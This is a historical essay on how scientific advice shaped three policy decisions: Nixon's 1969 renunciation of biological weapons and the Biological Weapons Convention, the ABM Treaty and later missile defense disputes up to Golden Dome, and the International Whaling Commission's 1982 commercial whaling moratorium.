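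Nixon heard the arguments on November 18, in a meeting of less than two hours. The minutes appear in a collection of documents edited by Mauroni (2014), *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that the program was cheap, that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe, and that nobody could be sure what the enemy had. But he conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Laird said that chemical weapons were a deterrent but biological weapons were not.

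A week later Kissinger issued the decision as the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). It renounced all biological warfare, whether meant to kill or to disable, and limited the program to defensive research. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The United States kept its chemical weapons as a deterrent but promised not to use them first.

### The argument for giving them up

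The argument started from the fact that germs take days or weeks to make people sick. They therefore cannot stop an army that is already attacking, and they would be slow in retaliation too. DuBridge told the meeting that an attack might take two weeks to become apparent and that retaliation might take another two.

Opponents of the weapons also argued, less convincingly, that nobody could control where the germs went. The interagency report listed uncertain control as a reason to give up lethal agents, but according to a footnote on the same page, tests had shown that control was possible in anything short of a strategic attack.

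Even if biological weapons had been perfectly predictable, they would have needed a purpose that nuclear weapons did not already serve. The National Security Council staff regarded lethal biological agents as weapons for killing whole populations and thought they would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Wheeler wanted biological weapons partly because a nuclear response risked escalation, but even he said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional or nuclear force. DuBridge thought chemical weapons could provide an alternative.

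The evidence so far shows only that the United States could do without biological weapons. Meselson's argument about cost gave it a reason to want other countries to do without them too, because rich countries have an advantage while mass killing is expensive. The interagency report found that a state with even a limited industrial base could acquire crude biological weapons, partly by adapting pharmaceutical plants. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, quotes Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, who warned in October 1969 that the spread of such weapons would reduce American power. This was a reason for the United States to disarm only if American restraint would also discourage other states or make a treaty possible, which nobody could test in advance.

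An American official could consistently believe both that the United States didn't need biological weapons and that it should fear their spread, because a weapon worth little to a country with thousands of nuclear warheads can be worth a great deal to a country with none. The two arguments would conflict if biological weapons were useless to every country, since the United States would then have had little reason to stop its enemies from spending money on them.

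Meselson considers his argument about cheap weapons unbeatable, but it is hard to show that it influenced Nixon. It does not appear among the interagency report's arguments against keeping a lethal capability, or in Kissinger's summary of both sides for the president. Officials may have heard it in conversation.

### Had the trials proved the opposite?

In his public statement, Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons demonstrably false. He argues that field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and that none of those in the American arsenal spread from person to person. He finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon was sending other countries a misleading message that biological weapons were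 not worth the effort.

Tucker is probably right that Nixon exaggerated, since the secret report was more positive about controlling the weapons than the public statement. But officials also expressed their doubts in private, where there was no foreign audience to mislead. The National Security Council staff wrote in a top secret paper that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility", and DuBridge told Nixon that scientists were unsure about epidemics. The Pentagon had also cut its annual spending on biological research since fiscal year 1964, from $39 million to about $30 million, even though the Shady Grove trials had gone well.

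The trials showed that a cloud could infect monkeys many miles away, but did not lead to a war plan in which the generals would prefer the cloud to a nuclear weapon.

### Vietnam, dead sheep and the Geneva Protocol

Nixon also had political reasons to act. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which drew growing criticism at home and at the United Nations. In 1967, thousands of scientists had petitioned President Lyndon Johnson about chemical and biological weapons. In 1968, a nerve gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep.

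A Senate committee voted in 1969 to eliminate the $16 million budget for offensive research on chemical and biological weapons, according to Wright. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists a law restricting the transport, open-air testing and procurement of lethal chemical and all biological agents. Nixon approved the law on November 19, 1969, the day after he met his advisers.

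In July 1969 the UN secretary-general called on all states to join the Geneva Protocol, and Britain proposed a separate treaty against biological weapons. The American ambassador to the UN warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled policy, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

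This pressure explains why the review happened in 1969 and why Nixon wanted a dramatic announcement, but it doesn't explain well why he chose to give up biological weapons. They had caused much less controversy than nerve gas, which had killed the sheep, or tear gas and herbicides, which were the subject of the dispute over Vietnam. Yet Nixon kept all three. The Geneva Protocol didn't require him to destroy any stocks either, since it covered only use.

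Biological and chemical weapons differed most in how much the military valued them. Wright suggests that Nixon partly satisfied his critics by renouncing the weapons with the least military use while keeping tear gas and herbicides for Vietnam. If the Joint Chiefs had valued biological weapons as highly as nerve gas, Nixon would probably have made some other concession.

### Toxins and the president's credibility

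The November decision did not mention toxins. Toxins are poisons made by living things, but chemists might learn to make some of them too, so officials could argue over whether they were biological or chemical weapons. The US stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. On December 31 Kissinger ordered another review.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using toxins however they were made. Laird's Defense Department wanted to allow only chemically synthesized toxins, although the United States could not yet produce them that way. The State Department wanted to renounce all toxins, and Meselson's paper for Kissinger, *What Policy for Toxins?*, argued for the same. Nixon agreed, and a memorandum of February 20, 1970, made the renunciation policy.

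According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that only one section of the paper had mattered to Nixon. It concerned the president's authority and credibility, contained no science, and borrowed a question from a Washington Post editorial writer: "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?" (Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas.) Meselson's account is secondhand and he gave it at 94, but it is the most direct evidence that a scientist's paper influenced either of Nixon's decisions.

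### A treaty without inspectors

Britain's proposed treaty covered only biological weapons. The Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical weapons in the same agreement, which stalled the talks until it dropped this demand in the spring of 1971. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped by showing that the United States was willing to negotiate. Diplomats finished the text that September. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and entered into force in 1975. It prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons.

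The convention has no provisions for verification, which is surprising given that American and Soviet negotiators had spent years arguing over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed. The US interagency report had warned that Britain's draft did not provide for on-site inspections and that the United States could not detect violations on its own. Accepting such a treaty might also make it harder to demand inspections in other negotiations.

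But the report also explained why the United States could accept the risk of signing. If the country was going to limit itself to research anyway, Soviet cheating would endanger it no more under a treaty than without one. Under a comprehensive test ban, however, the United States would have given up underground tests that it wanted, and would have needed to know that the Soviets had stopped too.

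Inspectors would have struggled in any case to tell defensive work from offensive work. Nixon's decision memorandum permitted research into the "offensive aspects" of germs if it was needed to plan defenses. As Wright points out, this meant that whether an experiment was allowed depended on the motive for it.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union joined the convention but violated it. Its program dated from 1928 and eventually became far larger than those of other countries, according to Tucker. In 1979 anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk, in what Wampler calls the deadliest accident of the Cold War's biological weapons programs.

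Nixon had promised that American intelligence would watch other countries' programs carefully, but it had little evidence about them. The interagency report described the evidence on Soviet biological weapons as much less firm than the evidence on chemical ones. The government's first annual review of the new policy still found the intelligence inadequate.

American conduct gave the Soviets some grounds for suspicion. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept 100 grams of anthrax, along with other agents and toxins, in violation of Nixon's orders. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet program. The program was already decades old by then, so they cannot explain why it existed.

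Regis calls Nixon's decision naive and one of the great failures of recent political history. Tucker finds this too harsh because he thinks many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had not discredited them. He names no such states, and the claim is hard to check. But Soviet cheating does not refute the argument about cheap weapons, which was mainly about states that could not afford a nuclear arsenal, because the Soviet Union already had one.

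Governments later tried to add a verification agreement to the convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001, citing doubts that the agreement could verify compliance and risks to US defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Meselson, who took part in one round of the talks, blames the drug industry's trade association for assuming that factory visits would hurt its members. He later asked the head of Merck, one of the largest drug companies, who said he would have welcomed the visits.

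## Missile defense: physicists' analyses and the ABM Treaty, 1967–2002

In May 1972, six weeks after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited systems for shooting down incoming warheads, leaving almost all of both countries' territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. Many American physicists had argued that such systems wouldn't protect cities and would lead the other side to build more missiles. Their doubts about protecting cities were evidence about whether the systems would be useful, the same kind of evidence that had counted against biological weapons. But physicists had no special authority to predict an arms race, which depended on how a foreign government would act.

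### How to get past a missile defense

Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe gave the best-known version of the technical case in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Bethe had defended at Geneva the theory that underground tests could be muffled. They wrote about Sentinel, a "thin" defense that the Johnson administration had announced six months earlier to protect American cities from a future Chinese missile force.

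Sentinel would use two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. The Spartan, with a range of several hundred kilometers, would destroy warheads above the atmosphere. The Sprint, with a range of 40 kilometers, would intercept any that got through. According to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, the computers would have 10 to 20 minutes to pick out the warheads, predict their paths and guide the interceptors.

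An attacker could use decoys against the Spartans. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker could also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that the radar detects a group of identical objects. The atmosphere strips the balloons away, but by then only the short-range Sprints can intercept the warhead, and each Sprint battery covers a small area.

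Nuclear explosions high above the ground could also blind the radars. They knock electrons loose from the surrounding air, which then absorbs and bends radar waves. An attacker could set off a warhead early for this purpose, and the defender's own interceptors might have the same effect.

A large enough attack would use up the interceptors, and a smaller one could target the radars, which were few, large and easy to damage. The National Academies' history calls the radars the weakest links because the whole system depended on them.

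The attacker could also choose among these methods after seeing what the defender had built. But a country with its first few missiles might not have good decoys. Laurence Lynn, an aide to Henry Kissinger, argued in 1970 that a system of 12 sites would give significant protection against China's first generation of long-range missiles.

### The price of one more warhead

Critics also said that an attacker could overcome a defense for much less than it cost to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more warhead costs the attacker $10 million, that one more interceptor, with its share of the radars, costs the defender the same, and that each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success. If the defender fires two interceptors at every warhead and their failures are independent, 9 percent of the warheads get through. To keep that rate from rising, the defender must spend $20 million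 for each warhead the attacker adds, twice the price of the warhead.

Now the attacker adds four balloons that the defender can't tell from the warhead. They cost $500,000 each, which brings the attacker's spending to $12 million. The defender must fire two interceptors at each of the five objects, for $100 million, and would match the attacker's spending only if interceptors cost $1.2 million each. With two interceptors fired at each object, 90 of every 1,000 warheads would still reach their targets. Firing four at each object would reduce that to about 8 but double the defender's cost.

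Missile silos are much cheaper to defend than cities. The defender can wait for the atmosphere to remove the balloon decoys, and needs only some of the silos to survive. Firing one interceptor at each warhead would stop 70 percent of them, and each interceptor would cost $10 million, the same as a warhead. When Bethe testified to senators in 1969, he accepted using Sprint missiles to protect silos but criticized the Spartan, according to Time's *The ABM*.

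These ratios favor an attacker who can afford to keep adding warheads, as the Soviet Union could. But a task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that money for an ABM system "might buy substantially more deterrence" than a major upgrade of the offensive force.

### From Sentinel to Safeguard

Science advisers had helped persuade Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy not to deploy a missile defense. In January 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara turned to science advisers to persuade President Johnson as well. The White House memorandum *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists seven past and serving science advisers and Pentagon research directors among those present. All but John Foster told Johnson not to deploy, according to *Advising or Legitimizing*, a critical account of how officials used scientists' advice.

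Johnson was also under pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Congress, which wanted to match a Soviet system around Moscow. Richard Nixon, then preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defense a campaign issue. Time reported a joke that Sentinel, the system the administration chose, was really a defense against Republicans. McNamara announced Sentinel on September 18, 1967, at the end of a speech mostly about why a large defense would fail. He cited the seven scientists as opponents of a large system but didn't mention that six of them opposed the small one too.

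After losing the argument inside the government, several of the advisers took it to Congress and the public. Bethe and three former officials testified before a Senate subcommittee in March 1969. That month Nixon, now president, replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same equipment, including the vulnerable radars. The new plan moved the system away from the cities, where residents had objected to nuclear weapons in their suburbs, and its main purpose was now to protect Minuteman missiles in their silos.

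The administration claimed scientific support that it often did not have. When senators asked Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard which outside scientists he had consulted, he named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky, who thought the decision to deploy missile defenses was unwise, testified that the two men had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour.

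Foster told the senators in 1970 that a panel of scientists had found that Safeguard would do what the Defense Department wanted. Two panel members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to say that the panel had made no such finding. The Pentagon then released the panel's report, which concluded that the country could devise a more cost-effective defense of Minuteman.

Safeguard's first phase survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie.

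### The dispute over the calculations

Safeguard also had expert supporters. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, accused the critics of miscalculating. George Rathjens of MIT had estimated that about a quarter of the 1,000 or so Minuteman missiles would survive a surprise attack by the Soviet force then projected. Wohlstetter estimated about 5 percent. The two disagreed about, among other things, how much blast a silo could withstand and how many warheads each Soviet missile would carry.

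At Wohlstetter's urging, the Operations Research Society of America, a professional society for specialists in mathematical decision analysis, investigated the debate. Its report filled the September 1971 issue of its journal, as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* notes. According to a summary by the columnist Joseph Alsop, reprinted in the Congressional Record item *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, the report held Rathjens guilty of "specific abuses of professional standards" and of omitting data that would have weakened his case. Rathjens and other critics wrote replies, and five of the twelve members of the society's council dissented. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) attacked the society, but the federation was hardly neutral either, since its chairman was Goldberger.

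Even if Wohlstetter was right about the danger to the silos, he could still have been wrong about Safeguard. In January 1970 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee warned that within a few years the United States could not count on even 300 Minutemen surviving an attack, and found that Safeguard would make little difference. A year later Kissinger's staff estimated that, against the worst threat expected in 1979, four Safeguard sites would save about 10 missiles, a small gain whether 50 or 250 would have survived without them.

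### How the argument reached Moscow

A treaty also required Soviet leaders to see missile defenses as a problem, and in the mid-1960s they did not appear to. American scientists had been arguing to Soviet colleagues that they were a problem at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs discussed arms control. At the 1964 conference in India, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defense and the arms race. A smaller group of Americans and Soviets, named for the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years.

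Emanuel Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that ideas of this kind led to the treaty. In his account, an American epistemic community, or network of like-minded experts, worked out the theory of arms control, the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union.

Governments also made this argument. The British foreign secretary raised concerns about ABM systems with Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in London in February 1967, according to notes held by the National Security Archive (1967). That June, Johnson had McNamara make the case to Kosygin over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin was not persuaded. He told Johnson that offensive weapons were the root of the problem, according to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*.

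The Foreign Service Journal (2020) suggests that the party leaders were baffled because the Soviet military controlled nuclear doctrine and they had never heard the argument in detail. By August, officials in Moscow were evidently debating it. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American official that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. The American thought he meant opponents in the Soviet military, according to a record in the National Security Archive.

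When arms talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, said an ABM race would threaten "equal security". He warned that even a thin system might grow into one that made a first strike easier.

The timing fits Adler's account, but the Soviets had other reasons to change their minds, and Adler lists several, including America's technological lead and the hope of saving money. Soviet engineers may also have reached the physicists' conclusion on their own. In August 1970 the CIA reported that Moscow had scaled back its missile defense system, probably because it recognized that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the system. Historians have few Soviet records to help them weigh these explanations.

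### A bargaining chip that Congress would not fund

The American record does not suggest that the scientists persuaded Nixon or Kissinger. In May 1969, Kissinger advised Nixon that a complete ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest" because it would improve the Soviets' ability to retaliate (documents in Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). When the science advisers criticized Safeguard in 1970, Kissinger wrote in the margin of a document that "we must get PSAC [the President's Science Advisory Committee] out of strategy" (described in National Security Archive, 2000).

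Nixon and Kissinger wanted Safeguard largely to trade it for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. In April 1970 they proposed that each side defend only its capital. Burr thinks they may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. The Soviets were interested, and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird worried about what would happen if Congress found out. The administration then spent more than a year trying to get better terms, at one point proposing four American sites to one Soviet site. In August 1971 Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites".

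Congress was unwilling to pay for a large system. Burr attributes this to worries about the arms race, distrust of the military-industrial complex and ABM's technical problems. *The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that Laird and Packard believed the United States could win an ABM race, but they came to favor tight limits when they saw that Congress would not fund one. A treaty would at least hold the Soviets to the same level.

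The physicists probably had most of their influence by giving senators technical reasons to oppose a weapon that the president wanted. Opposition from suburban residents and disenchantment with the Vietnam War also helped their cause. Paul Nitze, who lobbied for Safeguard, believed that the campaign against the system was really based on that disenchantment, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. When Kissinger defended the ABM Treaty to Congress in June 1972, he used the critics' argument that limiting defenses would reduce the incentive to build more missiles.

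### The terms of the treaty

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on May 26, 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. The treaty had no expiry date and banned any defense of a whole country. It allowed each side two sites, one for its capital and one for a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

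The ABM Treaty was much easier to verify than an underground test ban. Each side would monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide anything from it. A nationwide defense would need huge radars, which were good targets and hard to hide from satellites.

The United States declared its only Safeguard site, in North Dakota, fully operational in September 1975. Congress soon had it shut down.

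A separate five-year agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides then added many more warheads, so the ABM Treaty did not stop the arms race, though it may have slowed it.

### Leaving the treaty

Either party could withdraw from the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

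New assessments of the threat had strengthened the case for leaving the ABM Treaty. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to. A few weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. In 1999 American intelligence agencies judged that the United States would most likely face a North Korean missile threat within 15 years. The United States now wanted to stop a handful of missiles from a poor country, which could not keep adding warheads as the Soviet Union had.

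The technology had changed too. New interceptors were designed to destroy a warhead by hitting it, so no nuclear explosion would blind the radars. The treaty blocked some of the Pentagon's plans, including tests with radars built for other purposes and work on a space-based laser.

In *The Wrong Plan*, Garwin argued that decoys would still mislead an interceptor in space. He favored hitting a missile in its first few minutes of flight, before it could release them.

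The new assessments only partly explain the withdrawal. President Bill Clinton had much of the same intelligence, but in September 2000 he postponed deployment, partly because of Russian and Chinese objections. Bush had campaigned for missile defense, and the intelligence gave him and its other supporters a better argument for it. Some of them had wanted it for decades. Officials who hoped to build a large defense one day had insisted on the treaty's withdrawal clause in 1972. Paul Wolfowitz, Bush's deputy secretary of defense, had worked for the pro-Safeguard lobby in 1969 as one of Wohlstetter's students.

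### The dispute over Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much more ambitious defense, now called Golden Dome, meant to stop missiles from Russia and China as well as from smaller powers. That May he said it would cost about $175 billion and be ready by the end of his term. It would include orbiting interceptors that could attack missiles during their first minutes of flight. Garwin had also wanted to attack missiles that early, but not from space. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, even for a system meant to stop only one or two North Korean missiles.

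The American Physical Society, the country's main association of physicists, published its own assessment in 2025. The physicists considered only a small North Korean attack, but still expected many of the hard problems to remain unsolved for at least 15 years. Interceptors based in space circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a given launch site to help. The physicists estimated that stopping ten solid-fueled North Korean missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 1,600 for each missile. Even at $1 million per interceptor, countering each additional missile would cost $1.6 billion.

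Supporters of Golden Dome point out that launching satellites has become much cheaper. This lowers the price of each interceptor but doesn't reduce the number needed. Russia also has more freedom to respond by adding warheads, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

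## Whale stocks and the commercial whaling moratorium, 1960–2019

Whaling governments resisted biologists' warnings until their Antarctic industry had nearly collapsed, even though whalers who kill too many whales eventually put themselves out of business. That risk to the industry should have made the biologists' job easier than that of physicists who warned about missile defense. In 1982, governments voted for a complete halt to commercial whaling while biologists disagreed about whether one was necessary.

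The International Whaling Commission made both sets of decisions. Governments created it through a 1946 convention meant to conserve whales and so allow the "orderly development of the whaling industry". Any country can join, whether or not it hunts whales. A change to the hunting rules needs three quarters of the votes cast for or against, and a government that objects within 90 days doesn't have to obey it. Gambell (1993), who was then the commission's secretary, doubts in *International Management of Whales and Whaling* that governments would have approved the convention without this right to object.

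### One quota for every whale

The commission set a single limit for the Antarctic catch, measured in blue whale units. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, based on how much oil each produced. The first limit, 16,000 units, was little more than a guess by three scientists. One of them recalled that the other two preferred 16,000 to 15,000 or 20,000 because it looked more reliable (Andresen, *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*, 1993).

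Counting the catch in these units hid the decline in blue whales caught. If the fleets filled the limit one year with 8,000 blue whales and 16,000 fin whales, and some years later with 1,000 blue whales and 30,000 fin whales, the total would be 16,000 units both times, although the catch of blue whales had fallen by seven eighths. The limit never required anyone to stop killing blue whales, and they were the best target because a single chase produced a whole unit. A blue whale used for both meat and oil earned an average of $11,250 between 1950 and 1963, according to a figure cited in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (Peterson, 1992). Crews hunting fin whales therefore had good reason to shoot any blue whale they came across.

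The convention also barred the commission from dividing the total among countries, so every fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the season closed. Norway and the Netherlands left in 1959 because the whaling countries couldn't agree on national shares. The commission then set no Antarctic limit for two seasons.

In the 1950s, most members of the commission's Scientific Committee thought the catch limit was too high, but they had trouble saying by how much. According to Holdgate's (2007) review of Michael Heazle's book *Scientific Uncertainty and the Politics of Whaling*, the committee also censored itself by not proposing quotas it knew governments would reject. A history of whaling in *The Revelator* adds that leading whale biologists knowingly accepted excessive quotas because they hoped to gain influence later.

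### The Committee of Three

In the early 1960s the commission asked three outside experts on animal populations to study the Antarctic whales. They were Douglas Chapman of the United States, K. R. Allen of New Zealand and Sidney Holt of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Using catch records, biological data and new methods from fisheries research, they estimated how many whales were left and how many the fleets could take each year without reducing the stocks further.

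The commission considered the experts' reports in July 1963, according to *Some developments in Antarctic whaling, 1962–64* (1964). It followed their advice and protected humpbacks throughout the Southern Hemisphere and blue whales in most of the Antarctic. These measures probably cost the whalers little, because both species were already scarce. The experts' figures also implied a drastic cut in the overall limit, and the commission said it intended to make one by 1964.

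The whaling countries would not accept such a large cut, and the other members would not vote for a limit much higher than the scientists' figure. A special meeting in May 1965 agreed on 4,500 blue whale units for the next season, with further cuts over the following two years (Hansard, the record of Britain's Parliament, 1965). In 1967, for the first time, the commission set a limit below the scientists' estimate of what the whales could sustain. It kept using blue whale units until 1972.

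The scientists pressured governments as well as advising them. The chairman of the Scientific Committee threatened to resign, and the FAO's representative warned that his organization would stop cooperating if the commission used its findings only to deplete the whales more efficiently. But Andresen thinks a shortage of whales contributed at least as much to the cuts, since the fleets could no longer fill their quotas. Most countries had found Antarctic whaling unprofitable and sold their shares to Japan or the Soviet Union.

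Peterson treats whale biologists as an epistemic community and concludes that they shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Industry managers had more influence before then, and environmentalists had more afterward. The dates fit this account, but by the time the biologists had the most influence, whaling governments also had much less left to lose from limits on whaling.

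### The largest catch that can last

The experts based their calculations on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that hunters can take every year without shrinking the stock. A stock at its natural size doesn't grow, because deaths cancel out births. If hunting thins it out, the survivors have more food, so they breed earlier and more of their young survive. If hunting reduces it too far, too few mothers remain to produce many young.

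A hypothetical stock numbered 100,000 whales before hunting began. Each year it grows by 6 percent of its current size, multiplied by the fraction of the original stock that is missing. A stock of 90,000 would then grow by 540 whales a year (6 percent of 90,000, times one tenth). A stock of 50,000 would grow by 1,500, and a stock of 10,000 by 540 again. The maximum sustainable yield is 1,500 whales a year, and the stock must be at 50,000 to provide it.

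In 1974 the commission adopted the New Management Procedure, a set of rules based on this idea. It did so partly in response to a 1972 UN conference in Stockholm that had called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. For the imaginary stock, the rules would allow a catch of up to 90 percent of the maximum yield, or 1,350 whales, while the stock was at 50,000 or more. The limit would shrink if the stock fell below that, and hunting would stop below 45,000.

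The procedure required numbers that nobody knew very well. If biologists revised their estimate of the stock from 50,000 to 44,000, the limit would drop from 1,350 to zero. It would also drop to zero if the 50,000 estimate was correct but biologists raised their estimate of the original population to 115,000, because the cutoff would rise to 51,750.

A mistake about growth would be harder to notice. If the growth rate was really 2 percent instead of 6, a stock of 50,000 would grow by only 500 a year, and a catch of 1,350 would reduce it by 850. After five years the stock would have fallen by about 8.5 percent, which a survey could easily miss.

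Gambell says that annual updates to stock estimates often caused wide swings in the catch limits. By the early 1980s the Scientific Committee could hardly agree on any recommendations except for stocks that were already protected. In 1982 a majority of the committee decided that earlier estimates of Peru's Bryde's whales had been two to six times too high and that only about 1,000 were left, according to a congressional staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). The staff report openly favored a moratorium.

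### How uncertainty changed sides

Before the industry declined in the 1960s, whaling governments argued that estimates of whale stocks were too uncertain to justify expensive cuts. By the 1970s their opponents, including some former whaling countries, were citing many of the same uncertainties as reasons to stop whaling altogether. Heazle argues in *Scientific uncertainty and the International Whaling Commission* that science can't provide certainty, so policymakers treat scientific advice according to how useful it is to them. Holdgate suspects that some scientists who advised governments will think the book unfairly dismisses their influence.

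The second use of uncertainty was more reasonable than the first in at least one way. Whalers can resume hunting after an unnecessary ban, although some companies may close before then, but a stock may take decades to recover from a quota that was too high. Whaling governments had also created some of the uncertainty. In 1982 the Seychelles complained that other scientists could not check one set of Japanese sperm whale estimates because the data were unavailable.

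But scientists were more certain about some stocks than others. In 1980 the Scientific Committee considered Southern Hemisphere minke whales to be in a robust state, according to Mercer (1980), in *Canadian Delegation Report, 32nd Annual Meeting, International Whaling Commission*. Even the Seychelles, which proposed the moratorium, said in 1982 that these whales were clearly in no danger of extinction.

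### The vote of 1982

The Scientific Committee recommended catch limits for some stocks and several alternatives for others, but could not agree on a limit for North Pacific sperm whales. It did not recommend a general moratorium. Japan and Norway pointed out that the convention required the commission to base its decisions on scientific findings. The FAO told the commission that a global moratorium seemed to have no scientific justification. Holt, who had served on the Committee of Three and was now close to the environmental movement, disagreed. He thought a halt would let the commission do real science, including research on whales' social relations.

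On July 23, 1982, the commission voted for the moratorium by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against it. If two of the countries that voted yes had voted no, the proposal would have failed. The decision set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 Antarctic season. The commission also promised a comprehensive assessment by 1990, after which it would consider other limits.

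A moratorium proposal had failed in 1980 with 13 votes in favor and 9 against, well short of the required three quarters. By the 1982 vote, the number of supporters had nearly doubled, while the number of opponents had hardly changed. Eighteen countries joined the commission between 1980 and 1982, and most of them sympathized with the campaign against whaling. Andresen attributes much of the growth to lobbying by environmental organizations. By the end of the 1980s, 13 of the new members had not paid their fees.

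The campaign had made whaling a moral question. The delegate from St. Lucia compared killing sperm whales to melting down Rodin statues for dinner plates, and Antigua and Barbuda's delegate said that humane concerns mattered more than numbers. Governments without whalers could also look environmentally responsible by voting for a moratorium while giving up little themselves.

Andresen thinks politics, not science, drove the decision, though he acknowledges that as a Norwegian he may be biased. The American staff report says that scientific uncertainty helped persuade some undecided countries. Both could be right, because new members supplied most of the additional votes, but the margin was so small that a few cautious governments may have decided the result.

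Supporters of the moratorium also made a deal to get it passed. They abstained from voting on the 1983 quotas, which let the whaling countries add back to the quotas about 6,000 whales that an earlier round of voting had cut.

Governments were more selective about science when their own citizens hunted whales. In 1980 the Scientific Committee estimated that the bowhead whales hunted by Alaskan Inuit had fallen to between 6 and 23 percent of their original number, and advised that none be caught. The United States, a leading supporter of the moratorium, obtained a quota anyway because of the hunt's cultural and nutritional importance. Canada followed the committee on both issues, voting against the bowhead hunt and against the moratorium. It left the commission three weeks before the 1982 vote that adopted the moratorium.

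### A cautious formula that the commission never used

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union formally objected to the moratorium, which allowed them to keep whaling legally. Under American law, countries that undermined the commission stood to lose at least half of their fishing allocation in US waters. Japan agreed in 1984 to withdraw its objection and stopped commercial whaling in 1988, but it continued to kill whales under research permits. The American threat weakened once the United States excluded all foreign fishing vessels from its waters, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

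Meanwhile, the Scientific Committee developed a replacement for the procedure that had failed. In 1991 it recommended a formula by Justin Cooke, one of several that scientists had tested in computer simulations. This Revised Management Procedure needs only survey counts and records of past catches. The recommended version allowed no hunting of a stock below half its original size, and the commission raised that threshold to 54 percent. The imaginary stock of 50,000 whales, for which the old rules allowed a catch of 1,350, would have a limit of zero. If nobody surveys a stock for more than ten years, its limit starts to fall and can reach zero within a few years. Because uncertainty reduces the catch, whalers have a reason to pay for surveys.

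The commission provisionally accepted the formula in May 1994 without formal opposition, according to Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994). But it would not set quotas until members agreed on a wider system that included inspection, and they never did. Philip Hammond had resigned as chairman of the Scientific Committee in 1993 to protest the delay.

The ban continued even for abundant stocks, although there was a formula designed to cope with uncertainty. This suggests that uncertainty wasn't the main reason for the moratorium and that many governments objected to whaling itself. Their objection is a coherent moral position, but counting whales can't show whether it is right.

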